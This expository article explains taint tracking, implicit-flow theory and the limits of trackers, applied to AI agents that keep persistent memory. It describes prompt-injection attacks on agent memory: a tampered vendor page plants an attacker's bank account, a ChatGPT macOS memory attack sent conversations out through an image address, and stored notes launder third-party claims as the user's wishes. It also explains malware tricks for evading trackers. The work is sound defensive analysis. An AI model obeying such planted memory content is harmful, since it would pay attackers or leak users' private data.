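# Why taint tracking through persistent agent memory overtaints or undertaints

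## Taint tracking, agent memory and the two kinds of error

Taint tracking is a computer security technique that labels data from a particular origin and follows it through a running program, so that the system can refuse actions the data should not influence. Programmers have long used it on ordinary software, for instance to stop text from a web form from running as a database command. More recently, researchers have applied it to AI agents, programs in which a large language model reads documents and calls software tools on a user's behalf. Many agents now keep notes between sessions. The model condenses what it has read, stores the result and acts on it days or weeks later, but no exact rule determines which labels the condensed text should carry.

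### Sources, sinks and labels

*All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis*, by Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley, contains much of the working vocabulary. A *source* is a place where labelled data enters a program. A *sink* is an operation that the system checks against labels before letting it run. A *taint policy* specifies which inputs receive a label, how labels pass from an operation's inputs to its result, and what the system blocks at each sink.

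```
x := 2 * get_input()
y := 5 + x
goto y
```

Suppose the user types 20. Then x holds 40 and carries a taint label because the program computed it from user input. Adding an unlabelled 5 does not remove the label, so y holds 45 and is also labelled. The third line jumps to instruction 45. Attackers can hijack a program by supplying the address it jumps to, so the policy forbids jumps to labelled addresses, and the program halts. In an agent, the source might be a web page or an incoming email, and the sink might be a payment.

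A taint label records where data came from, not whether it is true, so taint tracking can show what influenced an agent's action but not what supports it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes influence from support and points out that a false memory entry can cause an action without supporting it.

Most systems need more than one label, so they also need a rule for labelling results computed from differently labelled data. Denning's 1976 paper, *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, supplied the rule that later work has mostly kept. It puts the labels in an order, where A → B means that data labelled A may flow into a place labelled B. The order must be transitive, because otherwise a program could use two permitted copies to move data somewhere it may not copy it directly. Any result computed from data labelled A and B gets a combined label,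 A ⊕ B, which must be their least upper bound, the least restrictive label into which both A and B may flow. Denning argued that if the rules allowed c := a + b but forbade c := a, a programmer could set b to zero and obtain the forbidden copy.

In this model, the combined label does not depend on the function that combined the inputs. A full copy of two files gets the same label as a one-word digest of them.

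*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this scheme to agents using two families of labels. *Integrity* labels mark how far data can be trusted. The simplest version has two labels, trusted and untrusted. Data may flow from trusted to untrusted but never back, so a mixture of the two is untrusted. A finer version lists everyone who might have written to the data. If A, B and C could write to one document and B, C and D to another, a text made from both is labeled with the union of the two lists, because all four could have shaped it.

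*Confidentiality* labels list who may see the data, and these lists shrink when data is combined. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text made from both. Although one kind of list grows and the other shrinks, the combined label is more restrictive in both cases. The checks at the sinks use these labels, so a consequential tool call may go ahead only if the choice of tool and all its arguments are trusted, and a message may go out only if every recipient is a permitted reader.

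### Explicit and implicit flows

Data can reach an output in two ways. In an *explicit flow* the program copies or computes it into the output:

```
a := get_input()
b := a + 5
```

In an *implicit flow* the data only decides what happens. Denning's example, with a starting value written in, is this:

```
b := 1
if a = 0 then b := 0
```

No statement here copies a into b, yet anyone who sees b afterwards knows whether a was zero. The flow is harder to track when a is not zero, because the assignment on the second line never runs. The value of b stays at 1, which still reveals that a was not zero, but a tracker that follows only executed statements records no flow. Tracking every flow of this kind exactly is impossible. Agents have implicit flows too. A web page that leads a model to pick one tool over another has influenced the outcome, even if none of the page's words appear in the tool's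 arguments.

### Overtainting and undertainting

A tracker is meant to detect which data a source has influenced, and it can err in two ways. It *overtaints* when it labels data that the source did not influence, and *undertaints* when it fails to label data that the source did influence.

| | Source influenced the data | Source did not influence the data |
|---|---|---|
| Tracker attaches the label | Correct | Overtainting (false positive) |
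| Tracker attaches no label | Undertainting (false negative) | Correct |

The undertainting rate is the share of influenced data that goes unlabeled, and the overtainting rate is the share of uninfluenced data that gets a label. In *SoK*, Yan and Yin call a tracker *sound* if it has no false negatives and *precise* if it has no false positives, though "precise" is also used loosely for a tracker whose false alarms are rare. Schwartz and his co-authors reserve "precise" for a system that makes neither error, but Yan and Yin's usage has the advantage of giving each error its own word. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a tracker that labels everything is sound and one that labels nothing is precise.

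Yan and Yin tie soundness to an older guarantee, *noninterference*. The tracker has missed nothing if no change to the labelled inputs can alter any unlabelled output while the unlabelled inputs stay fixed.

Even simple operations can force a choice between the two errors. Schwartz and colleagues consider a program that uses a labelled number to look up an entry in an unlabelled table. If the entry stays unlabelled, an attacker can choose any value in the table without being detected. If the entry inherits the label, the tracker flags harmless software. For example, the network tool tcpdump uses the first byte of each packet to choose a printing routine from a table, so every non-trivial run would raise an error under this policy.

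Long computations make precision harder still. Yan and Yin observe that a chain of sound steps is always sound, but a chain of precise steps is often imprecise. Suppose a program multiplies a single labelled bit by 3. The result is binary 00 or 11, so both bits need labels. If the program multiplies by 3 again, a tracker that handles each step separately must label all four bits of the result, because it doesn't record that the two bits it starts from are always equal. Multiplying by 9 in one step would need only two labels, because the result can only be 0000 or 1001. The tracker handled each multiplication by 3 precisely but lost the relationship between the bits. An agent that summarises its own summaries gives a tracker many chances to lose such relationships.

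### How an agent reads, remembers and acts

An agent runs in a loop. A program sends the language model the conversation so far and a list of available tools. The model replies with either an answer or a request to call a tool, for example to fetch a web page. If the model requests a tool, the program makes the call, appends the result to the conversation and sends the conversation back. This repeats until the model gives an answer. The model that chooses the tools is the *planner*.

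When the planner makes a choice, the user's request and the text of a stranger's web page are parts of one long string. This makes *indirect prompt injection* possible, in which someone hides instructions in a document, hoping the model will obey them. It also makes taint tracking difficult. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), information-flow control depends on keeping flows apart, but language models mix all their inputs. The cautious solution is the *union rule*, which gives a model's output the combined labels of everything in its prompt.

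A language model on its own retains nothing between sessions, so agents need a memory store. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) divides the life of a stored memory into formation, evolution and retrieval. In formation, the agent reads something, such as a document or conversation, and writes a note about it. Evolution is any later change to the stored notes, such as merging redundant ones, resolving conflicts between them or deleting some. In retrieval, the system selects the notes relevant to the current task and adds them to the prompt. A *derived note* is one that a model wrote from documents or other notes. After some months of use, a store may contain little else.

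*Learning to Remember* (2026) lists methods that agents use to retrieve memories, ranging from keyword search to searches guided by a language model. Other agents do not select memories at all. *After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that each keep a single memory file. The agent can edit this file, and the surrounding software silently places it at the top of the prompt in every new session.

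Merging does the most damage to labels. In *MEMOIR* (2026), a memory system for long-running agents, a periodic "sleep" step proposes clusters of related notes and has a model write one merged note for each cluster. The system replaces the cluster with the merged note if that note passes two quality checks and is short enough relative to the originals. The merged note inherits the highest importance score in the cluster. A taint tracker needs a similar rule for which of the old trust labels the merged note should inherit.

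Labels are saved with an agent's notes only if the system's designers choose to save them. FIDES, a planner built by Costa and colleagues, tracks labels through a single run, and *MemLineage* (2026) points out that it erases them when the run ends. If the agent wrote a note from an untrusted page on Monday, the note would come back on Thursday without a label unless the memory store had kept its own.

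### Twenty notes and one summary

Suppose an assistant holds 20 notes. Nineteen, including one about a dentist's appointment, come from the user's own messages and calendar. The twentieth comes from a vendor's web page that an attacker has altered to show the attacker's bank account number. The note contains the number exactly as it appears on the page, with no instruction and nothing that looks like an attack.

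A scheduled job runs overnight and sends all 20 notes to a model, which writes one summary. The summary mentions the appointment in one sentence and the vendor's account in another. A few days later, the user asks the assistant to email the appointment to a partner and to pay the vendor. The assistant retrieves the summary, and the planner prepares two tool calls.

If the summary carries the label "untrusted", as the union rule requires, both tool calls count as depending on untrusted text, and the check at the sink blocks both. Blocking the payment is right, but blocking the email is overtainting, because the vendor's page had nothing to do with the dentist. If the summary carries no label, the check allows both calls. The email is sent as it should be, but the payment to the attacker also goes through, which is undertainting.

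| Label on the summary | Email to the partner | Payment to the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted | Refused, wrongly (overtainting) | Refused, rightly |
| None | Sent, rightly | Sent to the planted account (undertainting) |

The unlabelled case is plausible. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models histories that included claims from sources with no authority to justify a later action, such as a third party's report, and examined the notes the models wrote. They tested seven models with seven ways of writing memories. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some notes gave such a claim better standing than it had, for instance by presenting it as a fact about the user. This happened to 17.8% of the claims on average, and the figure would presumably have been higher if the models had not left out about three quarters of the claims. Planners given claims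 stripped of their origin took the forbidden action 50.3% of the time.

The wording of a note can shift in the same direction. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an external page recommends resuming a certain workflow for future monitor setup, and the stored note labels the recommendation "user workflow memory". That label gives a planner that reads the note later good reason to treat the workflow as something the user wanted.

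*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a similar attack outside the laboratory, on the ChatGPT app for macOS. An untrusted document or website planted instructions in the app's long-term memory. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server by putting them in the address of an invisible image.

Confidentiality labels create the same problem. Suppose one of the 19 personal notes holds salary figures that only the user and an accountant may read, while the user and the partner may read all the others. Intersecting the lists of permitted readers leaves the user as the only person who may read the summary, so the partner cannot receive the dentist's appointment. If the system drops the label, the email may include the salary figures. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) includes a test case with this pattern, in which an agent stores a confidential revenue forecast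 on the first day. On the fourth, when the user asks for an operations report, the agent retrieves the note and writes the forecast into the report.

Labeling each sentence of the summary separately, untrusted for the bank account and trusted for the dentist, would give the right result for both requests, but the tracker would need to know which of the 20 notes influenced which sentence. The model that wrote the summary doesn't record this, and the tracker can't work it out from subject matter. If the vendor's page contained a line asking its reader to list all appointments an hour late, the sentence about the dentist would need the untrusted label too, even though it mentions no vendor or account.

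## Why implicit flows rule out an exact tracker

Exact tracking is impossible even in ordinary programs, where a tracker can read every line of code, largely because of implicit flows. Language models add another obstacle, because a tracker cannot look inside them to see which notes shaped which sentence. Researchers worked out the limit for ordinary programs between the 1970s and 2010, mostly for programs that handle secret and public data. Their arguments also apply to integrity, with untrusted data in place of secret data.

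### Checking a program before it runs

Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, described a check that a compiler can make before a program runs at all. The programmer gives every variable a fixed label, and the compiler rejects the program if any statement could move data against the ordering in Denning's lattice. It applies three rules:

- An assignment passes if the combined label of everything on its right-hand side may flow into the variable on the left.
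- A sequence of statements passes if each statement passes, because permitted flows are transitive.
- A conditional or a loop passes if its body passes and the combined label of everything in the condition may flow into every variable that the body could change.

The rule for conditionals and loops catches implicit flows. In `if secret = 1 then public := 1`, the assignment is harmless on its own because it only copies a constant. But the condition reads a secret and the body could change a public variable, so the compiler rejects the program whether or not the assignment runs.

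Denning and Denning proved that every program the compiler certifies is secure, so a sound check exists. But their proof covers only the flows that a program's text specifies, and they gave an example of a leak it does not cover. A loop repeatedly adds a secret number x to a running total and writes the number of rounds so far to a public file. Nothing in the text makes the file depend on x. Eventually the total grows too large for the machine to store, and the resulting error halts the program. Dividing the largest storable number by the last count in the file then gives roughly x. They proposed disabling all such error traps except those for which the program defines a response, because the compiler can check that response like any other code.

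The compiler also rejects harmless programs, such as this one:

```
if x = 0 then
    if x ≠ 0 then y := z
```

Suppose the policy forbids only flows from z to y. No run can satisfy both conditions, so z never reaches y. The compiler rejects the program anyway, because its rules depend on which variables appear in a statement and not on the values they can take. Step-by-step rules can also overtaint the results of arithmetic, as She, Chen and colleagues point out in *Neutaint* (2019). After s = a + b and t = s − b, t carries the label of b although it always equals a.

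A better compiler could recognise both of these cases, but no compiler could recognise every such case. Denning and Denning showed this with the statement "if f(x) halts then y := 0", where f can be any function. The assignment can run only if f halts, so a procedure that always decided correctly whether the flow can happen would solve the halting problem, which no procedure can do. Checking at run time doesn't avoid the problem either. They cite a result by Jones and Lipton that no mechanism can let a program start and then reject exactly its insecure runs.

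Fixed labels also cause trouble for shared code. A sorting routine that must accept secret data has to declare its inputs secret, so its outputs are labelled secret too, even when the caller has sorted a public list. Denning and Denning solved this by working out the label afresh at each call, for routines whose results depend only on their inputs. Run-time trackers extend the idea to every statement.

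### The program-counter label

A tracker that works while the program runs should raise fewer false alarms, because it deals only with what the program does. In the example with the contradictory conditions, the assignment y := z would never run, so the tracker would not raise an alarm. But to catch implicit flows, it needs a record of why the program reached a given statement. Fenton's solution, from *Memoryless Subsystems* (1974), is to label the program counter, which keeps track of the next instruction. This *program-counter label* combines the labels of all the data that determined whether the program would reach that statement.

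The following program transfers a one-bit secret using only a branch:

```
public := 0
if secret = 1 then public := 1
```

Denning describes how Fenton's machine handles such code. Suppose the secret is 1 and both variables have fixed labels.

1. The program-counter label starts as "public", and the machine stores 0 in the public variable.
2. At the `if`, the machine saves the current program-counter label on a stack and combines it with the label of the condition. The program-counter label is now "secret".
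3. At `public := 1`, the machine combines the label of the constant, which is "public", with the program-counter label. The result is "secret", which may not flow into a public variable, so the machine skips the assignment.
4. When the conditional ends, the machine takes the saved label off the stack, and the program-counter label is "public" again.

If the secret is 0, the machine has no assignment to check and the public variable stays at 0. The variable is 0 in both cases, so it reveals nothing. Fenton proved that when labels are fixed, a machine needs to check only the assignments it executes. No public variable can change inside a secret branch, so the public variables are the same whether the machine takes the branch or skips it.

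### The branch not taken

Fixed labels don't suit a variable, or an agent's memory file, that holds secret data at one time and public data at another. *Flow-sensitive* tracking lets a variable's label change with its contents. Russo and Sabelfeld, in *Dynamic vs. Static Flow-Sensitive Security Analysis*, illustrate the benefit with a program that sets a secret variable to 0 and then branches on it. The branch reveals nothing because the 0 has already replaced the secret. A flow-sensitive tracker can accept this program, which a tracker with fixed labels rejects.

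With changeable labels, the machine relabels the variable in the one-bit program as secret if it takes the branch and carries out the assignment. If it skips the branch, the variable keeps its public label, so the label is correct only when the branch is taken. Austin and Flanagan (2010) call such data *partially leaked* in *Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis*.

A second variable turns the partial leak into a complete one. Denning reproduces a program of Fenton's in which a is secret and the constants are public:

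```
b := false; c := false
if not a then c := true
if not c then b := true
```

| | a is true | a is false |
|---|---|---|
| After line 1 | b and c are false and public | b and c are false and public |
| After line 2 | The program skips the assignment; c is still false and public | The program assigns to c; c is true and secret |
| After line 3 | The program assigns to b under a public condition; b is true and public | The program skips the assignment; b is still false and public |

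In both runs, b ends up equal to a but has a public label. When a is true, c has no secret label to pass to b. When a is false, c has the label, but the program skips the only assignment that could have passed it to b.

Never lowering the program-counter label once the program has read a secret does not prevent the leak either. Denning showed this by splitting the program between two processes that share c. The first process runs the branch on a and ends. The second then runs the branch on c, starting with a fresh program-counter label. If a is true, c still has a public label when the second process reads it, so the leak occurs as before. An agent that writes a note in one session and reads it in another has the same structure.

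### Why one run is not enough

No better rule for reading the record of a run would solve the problem, because the record does not contain the answer. Suppose someone edits Fenton's program so that the branch on a does nothing:

```
b := false; c := false
if not a then skip
if not c then b := true
```

In the edited program c is always false, so b ends up true whatever a is. When a is true, both programs test a, skip the branch, test c and set b to true, with the same values at every step. The two records are identical, even though b reveals a in Fenton's program and not in the edited one. The programs differ only in what they would have done if a had been false.

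Noninterference is a requirement on such comparisons between runs, so showing that a program violates it takes two runs. Many other security rules apply to one run at a time. For example, a program breaks the rule "never jump to a labelled address" at a definite moment, and a monitor can enforce the rule by stopping the program just before. Such rules are called *safety properties*. Russo and Sabelfeld cite McLean (1994) for the result that noninterference is not a safety property, and Schneider (2000) on which policies a monitor can enforce. Clarkson and Schneider later introduced the term *hyperproperties* for requirements on whole sets of runs, which include noninterference.

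A monitor can still guarantee noninterference by enforcing a stricter rule that is a safety property. For example, it could stop every program immediately. Russo and Sabelfeld point out that what matters is whether the stricter rule rejects too many useful programs.

### Stricter rules and what they reject

According to Denning, Fenton and the team of Gat and Saal both proposed an early repair that undoes the branch's effects. When a conditional ends, the machine restores the previous value and label of every variable whose label rose inside it. In Fenton's program, c returns to false after the second line, so b ends up true for either value of a. This removes the leak, but later code can no longer use anything that a secret branch computed and stored in a public variable.

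Austin and Flanagan (2009), in *Efficient purely-dynamic information flow analysis*, instead used a run-time check that became known as *no-sensitive-upgrade*. They trace the idea to a dissertation by Zdancewic. The check stops the program whenever code inside a secret branch tries to assign to a variable that holds public data. Fenton's program therefore stops at the second line if a is false and finishes with b true if a is true.

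An observer can still tell the two cases apart by whether the program finished. No-sensitive-upgrade guarantees *termination-insensitive noninterference*, which requires only that the runs that finish agree on their public outputs. According to Austin and Flanagan, stopping may leak one bit, or somewhat more if the program produces output along the way. A system that refuses an operation and lets the program continue can leak far more. Denning describes a program that transmits a secret number x by committing x violations, which its owner then counts in the log of aborted operations.

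No-sensitive-upgrade also stops programs that leak nothing. In this one x is secret:

```
y := false
if x then y := true
return true
```

The program returns true in every case, but the check stops it when x is true. To avoid such false alarms, Austin and Flanagan proposed *permissive upgrade* in 2010. It adds a label that marks data as partially leaked, meaning the same variable might have a public label in some other run. A program may store or overwrite partially leaked data, but it must stop if it branches on the data, calls it as a function or uses it to choose which memory location to write to. The example above now finishes for both values of x, because the program never tests y. Fenton's program still stops when a is false, but one line later, at the branch on c. Austin and Flanagan proved that every run that finishes under no-sensitive-upgrade also finishes under permissive upgrade,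 with the same result.

Permissive upgrade still raises false alarms. Russo and Sabelfeld give an example in which s is secret and p starts out public:

```
if s then p := 1 else p := -1
if p then p := 1 else p := -1
```

Both branches of the first line assign to p, so p should have the label "secret" in every run. A monitor that follows only one branch cannot detect that the other also assigns to p, so it wrongly marks p as partially leaked and stops at the second line, whatever the value of s.

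A programmer can prevent the stop by raising the label of p to "secret" just before the test, which makes the label the same in all runs. Austin and Flanagan also showed how the system could find where a program needs these upgrades. In a trial phase, it adds one wherever the program would otherwise have stopped. The system cannot guarantee noninterference while it is still adding upgrades, but a program has only finitely many places for them, so it eventually stops adding them.

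A later method, described in *Multiple facets for dynamic information flow* (Austin and Flanagan, 2012), avoids stopping the program at all. It simulates several runs at once, one for each level of access. A variable can hold two values, a real one for observers who may see the secret and a substitute for everyone else. Suppose the substitute for a is false. The system runs Fenton's program on both values, and observers without access always receive the result for the substitute, b = false. That result reveals nothing about the real a because it never depends on it.

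This approach requires extra computation, and the answer it gives outsiders may be useless to them. If n sources each have their own label, a single value may need up to 2ⁿ versions, which is more than a million for 20 sources. In practice, many versions would be identical.

### Russo and Sabelfeld's theorem

Each of these methods stops harmless programs, changes what the program does, or executes code that the real run would have skipped. In 2010 Russo and Sabelfeld proved that a flow-sensitive monitor must do at least one of these.

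The result was unexpected because monitors had compared well with static checks when labels were fixed. Sabelfeld and Russo's *From dynamic to static and back* had shown that, for a simple programming language, a run-time monitor and a Denning-style static check both guarantee termination-insensitive noninterference. The monitor also accepted more programs, so it seemed reasonable to expect that changeable labels would only increase its advantage.

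The theorem uses as its yardstick a flow-sensitive static analysis that Hunt and Sands published in 2006. It states that no monitor can have all four of these properties:

1. *No looking ahead.* The monitor's treatment of a command does not depend on the commands that come after it.
2. *No looking aside.* When the program takes one branch, the monitor's treatment of the run does not depend on what the other branch contains.
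3. *Soundness.* If two runs start with the same public data, their public outputs agree, except that one run may fall silent before the other.
4. *Permissiveness.* If Hunt and Sands's analysis accepts a program, the program runs under the monitor as it would without one.

A monitor with the first two properties is *purely dynamic*. It knows only what the current run has done so far.

The aim is to prove that no purely dynamic, permissive monitor can be sound. The proof uses a variant of Fenton's program, but it also works on the original if a last line is added that outputs b publicly.

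Suppose first that a is false, and that `skip` replaces the assignment to b in the third line. The edited program always outputs false, and Hunt and Sands's analysis accepts it because nothing assigns to b after the first line. By permissiveness, the monitor must let it output false. Because a is false, the program sets c to true and does not enter the edited branch. Since the monitor does not look aside, it must treat Fenton's program the same way, so Fenton's program also outputs false.

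Now suppose that a is true, and take the earlier edited program, in which the branch on a does nothing. That program always outputs true, and the analysis accepts it because no assignment depends on a. The monitor must therefore let it output true. The edited program differs from Fenton's program only in a branch that neither takes when a is true, so the monitor must let Fenton's program output true as well.

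Under this monitor, Fenton's program outputs the value of the secret a, so the monitor is not sound. The argument relies on the condition on looking ahead, which ensures that changing one statement in the middle of a program does not change how the monitor handles the earlier statements.

The proof needs only assignments, branches and one output, so using a richer programming language does not help. Russo and Sabelfeld point out that because the proof uses no loops, the theorem also holds for the stronger form of noninterference, in which secrets must not affect whether a program finishes.

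Their result led Russo and Sabelfeld to a mistake in the purely dynamic rules that Ørbæk published in 1995 for tracking whether data in a running program can be trusted. They rewrote the counterexample with loops in place of conditionals, and the rules failed on it. A value from an attacker determines the final value of a second variable, but the rules still label that variable as trusted.

### Reading the other branch

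The theorem does not cover monitors that also examine the branches a program skips. Denning had already proposed such a mechanism in the 1970s. The compiler finds the variables that could receive an implicit flow and inserts instructions that raise their labels at the end of the conditional, even if the program skipped the assignment. Russo and Sabelfeld built a general version that works at run time. When their monitor reaches a secret condition, it scans the branch not taken, lists the variables that branch could change, and raises their labels where the branches rejoin.

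On Fenton's program, this correctly labels b "secret" for both values of a. If a is true, the scan of the second line finds the assignment to c, so c becomes secret and the assignment to b then runs under a secret condition. If a is false, the assignment to c runs and makes c secret, and the scan of the third line finds the assignment to b.

Russo and Sabelfeld proved that this hybrid monitor is sound and accepts every program that Hunt and Sands's analysis accepts. It also accepts some programs that the analysis rejects, such as their example of a loop that prints x on every pass and stores a secret in x only at the end of the last pass. The static analysis rejects this program because it must give x a single label that holds on every pass. The monitor accepts it because x is still labeled public each time the program prints it.

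The hybrid monitor still overtaints. If h is secret, the statement `if h = h then p := 1 else p := 0` always sets p to 1, but the monitor labels p as secret because the condition contains h. The monitor also has to read the branch that did not run, which is a serious obstacle if the computation is a call to a language model.

### How often a tracker has to be wrong

These results don't give an error rate. By the theorem, every purely dynamic flow-sensitive monitor leaks or intervenes unnecessarily on at least one program, but a given workload might contain no such programs or many. No-sensitive-upgrade, permissive upgrade, faceted values and the hybrid monitor are all sound in the termination-insensitive sense, but the theory rules out a tracker that is sound and also never raises a false alarm on any program.

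Undecidability likewise rules out only a method that works for every program. If a deterministic program always finishes and reads a single secret bit, running it with both values of the bit shows exactly whether the bit affects the output for given public inputs. With k secret bits, the test takes 2ᵏ runs, so the obstacle for such programs is computing time.

Russo and Sabelfeld left it to case studies to show how much their theorem matters in practice. They asked how many real programs a static analysis accepts but a dynamic monitor rejects, and for how many the reverse is true. They wrote that either number might be too small to justify the extra machinery.

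## What trackers for ordinary programs measured

Studies of working tools partly answer the question that Russo and Sabelfeld left open. Researchers have run trackers on login code, phone apps, web servers and scripts in web pages, and counted the false alarms and missed attacks. Most of the usable tools followed explicit flows and ignored nearly all implicit ones. This worked tolerably well on programs whose authors meant no harm but failed on programs written to evade tracking.

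### Labels on addresses

Even a tracker that ignores branches needs a rule for whether a label on a memory address passes to the data stored there. Schwartz and colleagues used tcpdump to show that either choice can cause errors. TaintCheck, a tracker for compiled programs, lets the user choose.

Labels also accumulate, because the basic rules add them but never remove them. Programs for x86 processors often clear a variable with the instruction `b := a xor a`, which gives 0 whatever a holds. The ordinary rule still labels b whenever a has a label, so some trackers treat this instruction as a special case. Cryptographic hashes are harder to classify. An attacker who supplies the input can change the hash but cannot in practice make it equal a chosen value, so Schwartz and colleagues suggest that some applications can treat the hash as unlabelled. Someone has to identify each such pattern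 in advance for a tracker to make an exception for it.

Dongdong She and colleagues measured how accurate trackers are on six real programs. They used the code that parses input files to work out which bytes of a file most influence what the program does, then compared these with the bytes each tracker identified. Their neural-network method averaged 68% accuracy, about 10% better than Libdft, the best of the three rule-based trackers they tested.

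A check at the sink can also come too late. Suppose an attacker overwrites the address a function will return to. The tracker raises an alarm only when the function finishes and the program tries to jump to that address. If the function has changed a file or sent data over the network by then, stopping the program does not undo it.

In 2009 and 2010, researchers disputed the use of *pointer tainting*, which passes labels through addresses. Some wanted to use it to catch keyloggers, malicious programs that record what a user types. An operating system typically converts a key's number into a character by looking it up in a table, so a tracker that ignores addresses loses the label on a keystroke almost immediately. But operating systems also use addresses to link their own records together. If a labelled number is used to calculate one address, everything the system reads through that address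 becomes labelled, including further addresses, and the label can spread to data unrelated to the keyboard.

In 2009 Slowinska and Bos argued that pointer tainting inherently produces both false positives and false negatives. *Tainting is not pointless* (2010) replied that many of their arguments applied only to malware analysis, not to protecting ordinary programs against memory corruption. Slowinska and Bos maintained their criticism of pointer tainting in *Pointer Tainting Still Pointless* (2010), but acknowledged in the subtitle that tainting in general has a point.

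### False alarms from implicit flows

In *Implicit Flows*, King, Hicks and colleagues (2008) studied the drawbacks of tracking every implicit flow by running a static checker called JLift on six Java security functions. Three were login methods from a library for SSH, a remote-access protocol, and three were cryptographic routines. JLift applies rules like Denning and Denning's, with a program-counter label for branches. King and colleagues labelled sensitive data such as keys as secret and the output channels as public. They then examined the alarms by hand and counted an alarm as real only if they could confirm that the program could follow the flagged path.

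| Function | Explicit-flow alarms | Implicit-flow alarms | False implicit-flow alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password login | 0 | 7 | 3 (43%) |
| Keyboard-interactive login | 0 | 23 | 19 (83%) |
| Public-key login | 0 | 170 | 111 (65%) |
| RSA encryption | 3 | 215 | 186 (87%) |
| MD5 hashing | 4 | 205 | 199 (97%) |
| DES encryption | 10 | 250 | 207 (83%) |
| Total | 17 | 870 | 725 (83%) |

All 17 alarms about explicit flows identified real leaks. A tool that ignored implicit flows would have raised no false alarms on this code, but it would have missed 145 of the 162 real leaks, including every leak in the login methods.

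Almost all the false alarms came from possible run-time errors. A Java program fails with such an error if, for example, it reads past the end of an array or calls a method on a missing object. If this happens inside a branch that depends on a secret, anyone who sees the crash learns something about the secret. A sound checker must therefore raise an alarm for every operation in such a branch unless it can prove that the operation won't fail. Five types of run-time error produced 757 alarms, of which 706 were false. Flows from ordinary branches produced 46 alarms, of which only 14 were false.

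One of these alarms was for a line that creates an array in the public-key login code. A negative size would crash the program, and the crash could reveal whether a username exists on the system. King and colleagues found that the size came from the length of another array, which can never be negative. JLift could not detect this because it analyzes possible errors one function at a time. A better analysis would remove many such alarms, but whether a run-time error can occur is undecidable in general.

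Most of the real leaks were minor. The size of the encrypted output, for example, depended on the size of the secret input. Several leaks in the login code revealed that a username was valid, but only after the user had entered the right password. King and colleagues counted every violation of noninterference as real without judging how much harm it could do, so their count of 145 leaks overstates the number of practical attacks.

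Programmers who use such checkers spend much of their effort on errors they believe cannot happen. The voting system Civitas has over 13,000 lines of Jif, the Java variant on which JLift is based. King and colleagues found 568 empty error handlers in it, and in 429 of them the programmers had named the error "imposs". The checker accepts these handlers without proof that the errors are impossible.

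### When implicit flows matter

The six functions handle secrets directly, so implicit flows were likely to matter there. Staicu, Schoepe and colleagues (2019) tested a wider range of code in *An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript*. They ran 56 programs with known security problems and recorded which flows a tracker had to follow to detect each problem. Forty-six were packages for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser. An attacker could use them to run commands, stall a server with specially written text, or read leftover data from memory. The other ten were browser scripts, most of which gathered information about a visitor's device or browsing history.

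Staicu and colleagues divide implicit flows into two kinds. An *observable* implicit flow occurs when the program assigns to a variable inside a branch it takes. A *hidden* implicit flow occurs when the program skips the assignment, as in Fenton's example, where an unchanged variable reveals the secret.

Tracking explicit flows was enough to detect the problems in all 46 Node.js packages. The browser scripts also required tracking observable implicit flows. For example, a script can find out which fonts a computer has by measuring the width of text on the page. It then branches on the width and reports the result by requesting an image from a server. The branch determines what the script sends, so the request need not contain the measurement.

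Hidden implicit flows occurred in only five of the 56 programs, and tracking them revealed no additional security problem. Tracking observable implicit flows in the Node.js packages produced extra reports for five packages, but Staicu and colleagues judged every extra report to be a false positive.

One package runs part of a database query as code, a real vulnerability that explicit tracking detects. The query also determines whether the program creates a certain object, so a tracker that follows branches marks the constants stored in that object as tainted. If the program later ran one of those constants as code, the tracker would report an attack, even though the attacker could control only whether the constant ran, not what it contained.

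Tracking more flows also increased *label creep*, the gradual spread of restrictive labels through a program's data. Staicu and colleagues found that the label creep ratio was 45.4% lower on average when tracking only explicit flows than when also tracking observable implicit flows. In the browser scripts, adding observable implicit flows raised the average number of operations the tracker processed from 5,919 to 19,555. The stricter run-time checks also stopped programs often. No-sensitive-upgrade raised 5.46 times as many alarms as permissive upgrade, and most of the permissive-upgrade alarms did not correspond to any flow from a source to a sink.

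These results support using simple trackers for code whose developers are not trying to leak anything. They are weaker evidence about hidden flows, because earlier research had already found all 56 problems and Staicu and colleagues did not choose the programs to be representative. The sample may therefore lack attacks that can be detected only by tracking hidden flows. The researchers expect that attackers would have more reason to use hidden flows once defences block the easier routes.

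### Programs written to evade tracking

Malware writers can add as many implicit flows as they need. *On the Limits of Information Flow Techniques for Malware Analysis and Containment* (Cavallaro, Saxena and Sekar, 2008) illustrates this with a method by Stinson and others for detecting bots, programs that carry out a remote attacker's commands. The method checks whether data from the network reaches a sensitive operation, for example as the name of a file to open.

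Stinson's implementation treated two pieces of data as related if they matched, shared a long run of characters or overlapped in memory. A bot can escape this comparison by scrambling a command when it arrives and unscrambling it before use. Tracking data through each assignment would defeat this trick, but the bot could then use a branch inside a loop to copy a command of any length, one bit at a time. A program-counter label catches the copy, but it also flags harmless software. Cavallaro and colleagues give the example of a weather or stock-price program that downloads data and saves it as text or as an image, depending on the first byte. The downloaded data determines the file's name, so the program looks like a bot that opens files on command.

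The program-counter label still does not catch hidden implicit flows. Cavallaro and colleagues use a variant of Fenton's program to copy a bit into a variable that stays unlabelled in every run. A hybrid monitor could detect this by analysing the skipped branch, but malware usually arrives as compiled code, where it is often impossible to tell which memory locations that branch would have changed. Developers of ordinary software can clear false alarms by marking harmless flows in the code, but nobody can rely on a malware author's marks.

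A browser extension has more ways to evade tracking because it shares memory with the browser. It can replace an unlabelled address in the browser's data with the address of a password, and the browser then sends out the password. The extension never reads the password, so a tracker that checks whether extensions handle secrets misses the leak.

Cavallaro and colleagues conclude that the remaining defence is to treat all output from an untrusted program as untrusted, and as secret if the program has read any secret. This stops the evasions that rely on branches, but it makes tracking data inside the program pointless and would make every program that uses the network look like a bot. The union rule for language models is the same approach applied to a model call instead of a program.

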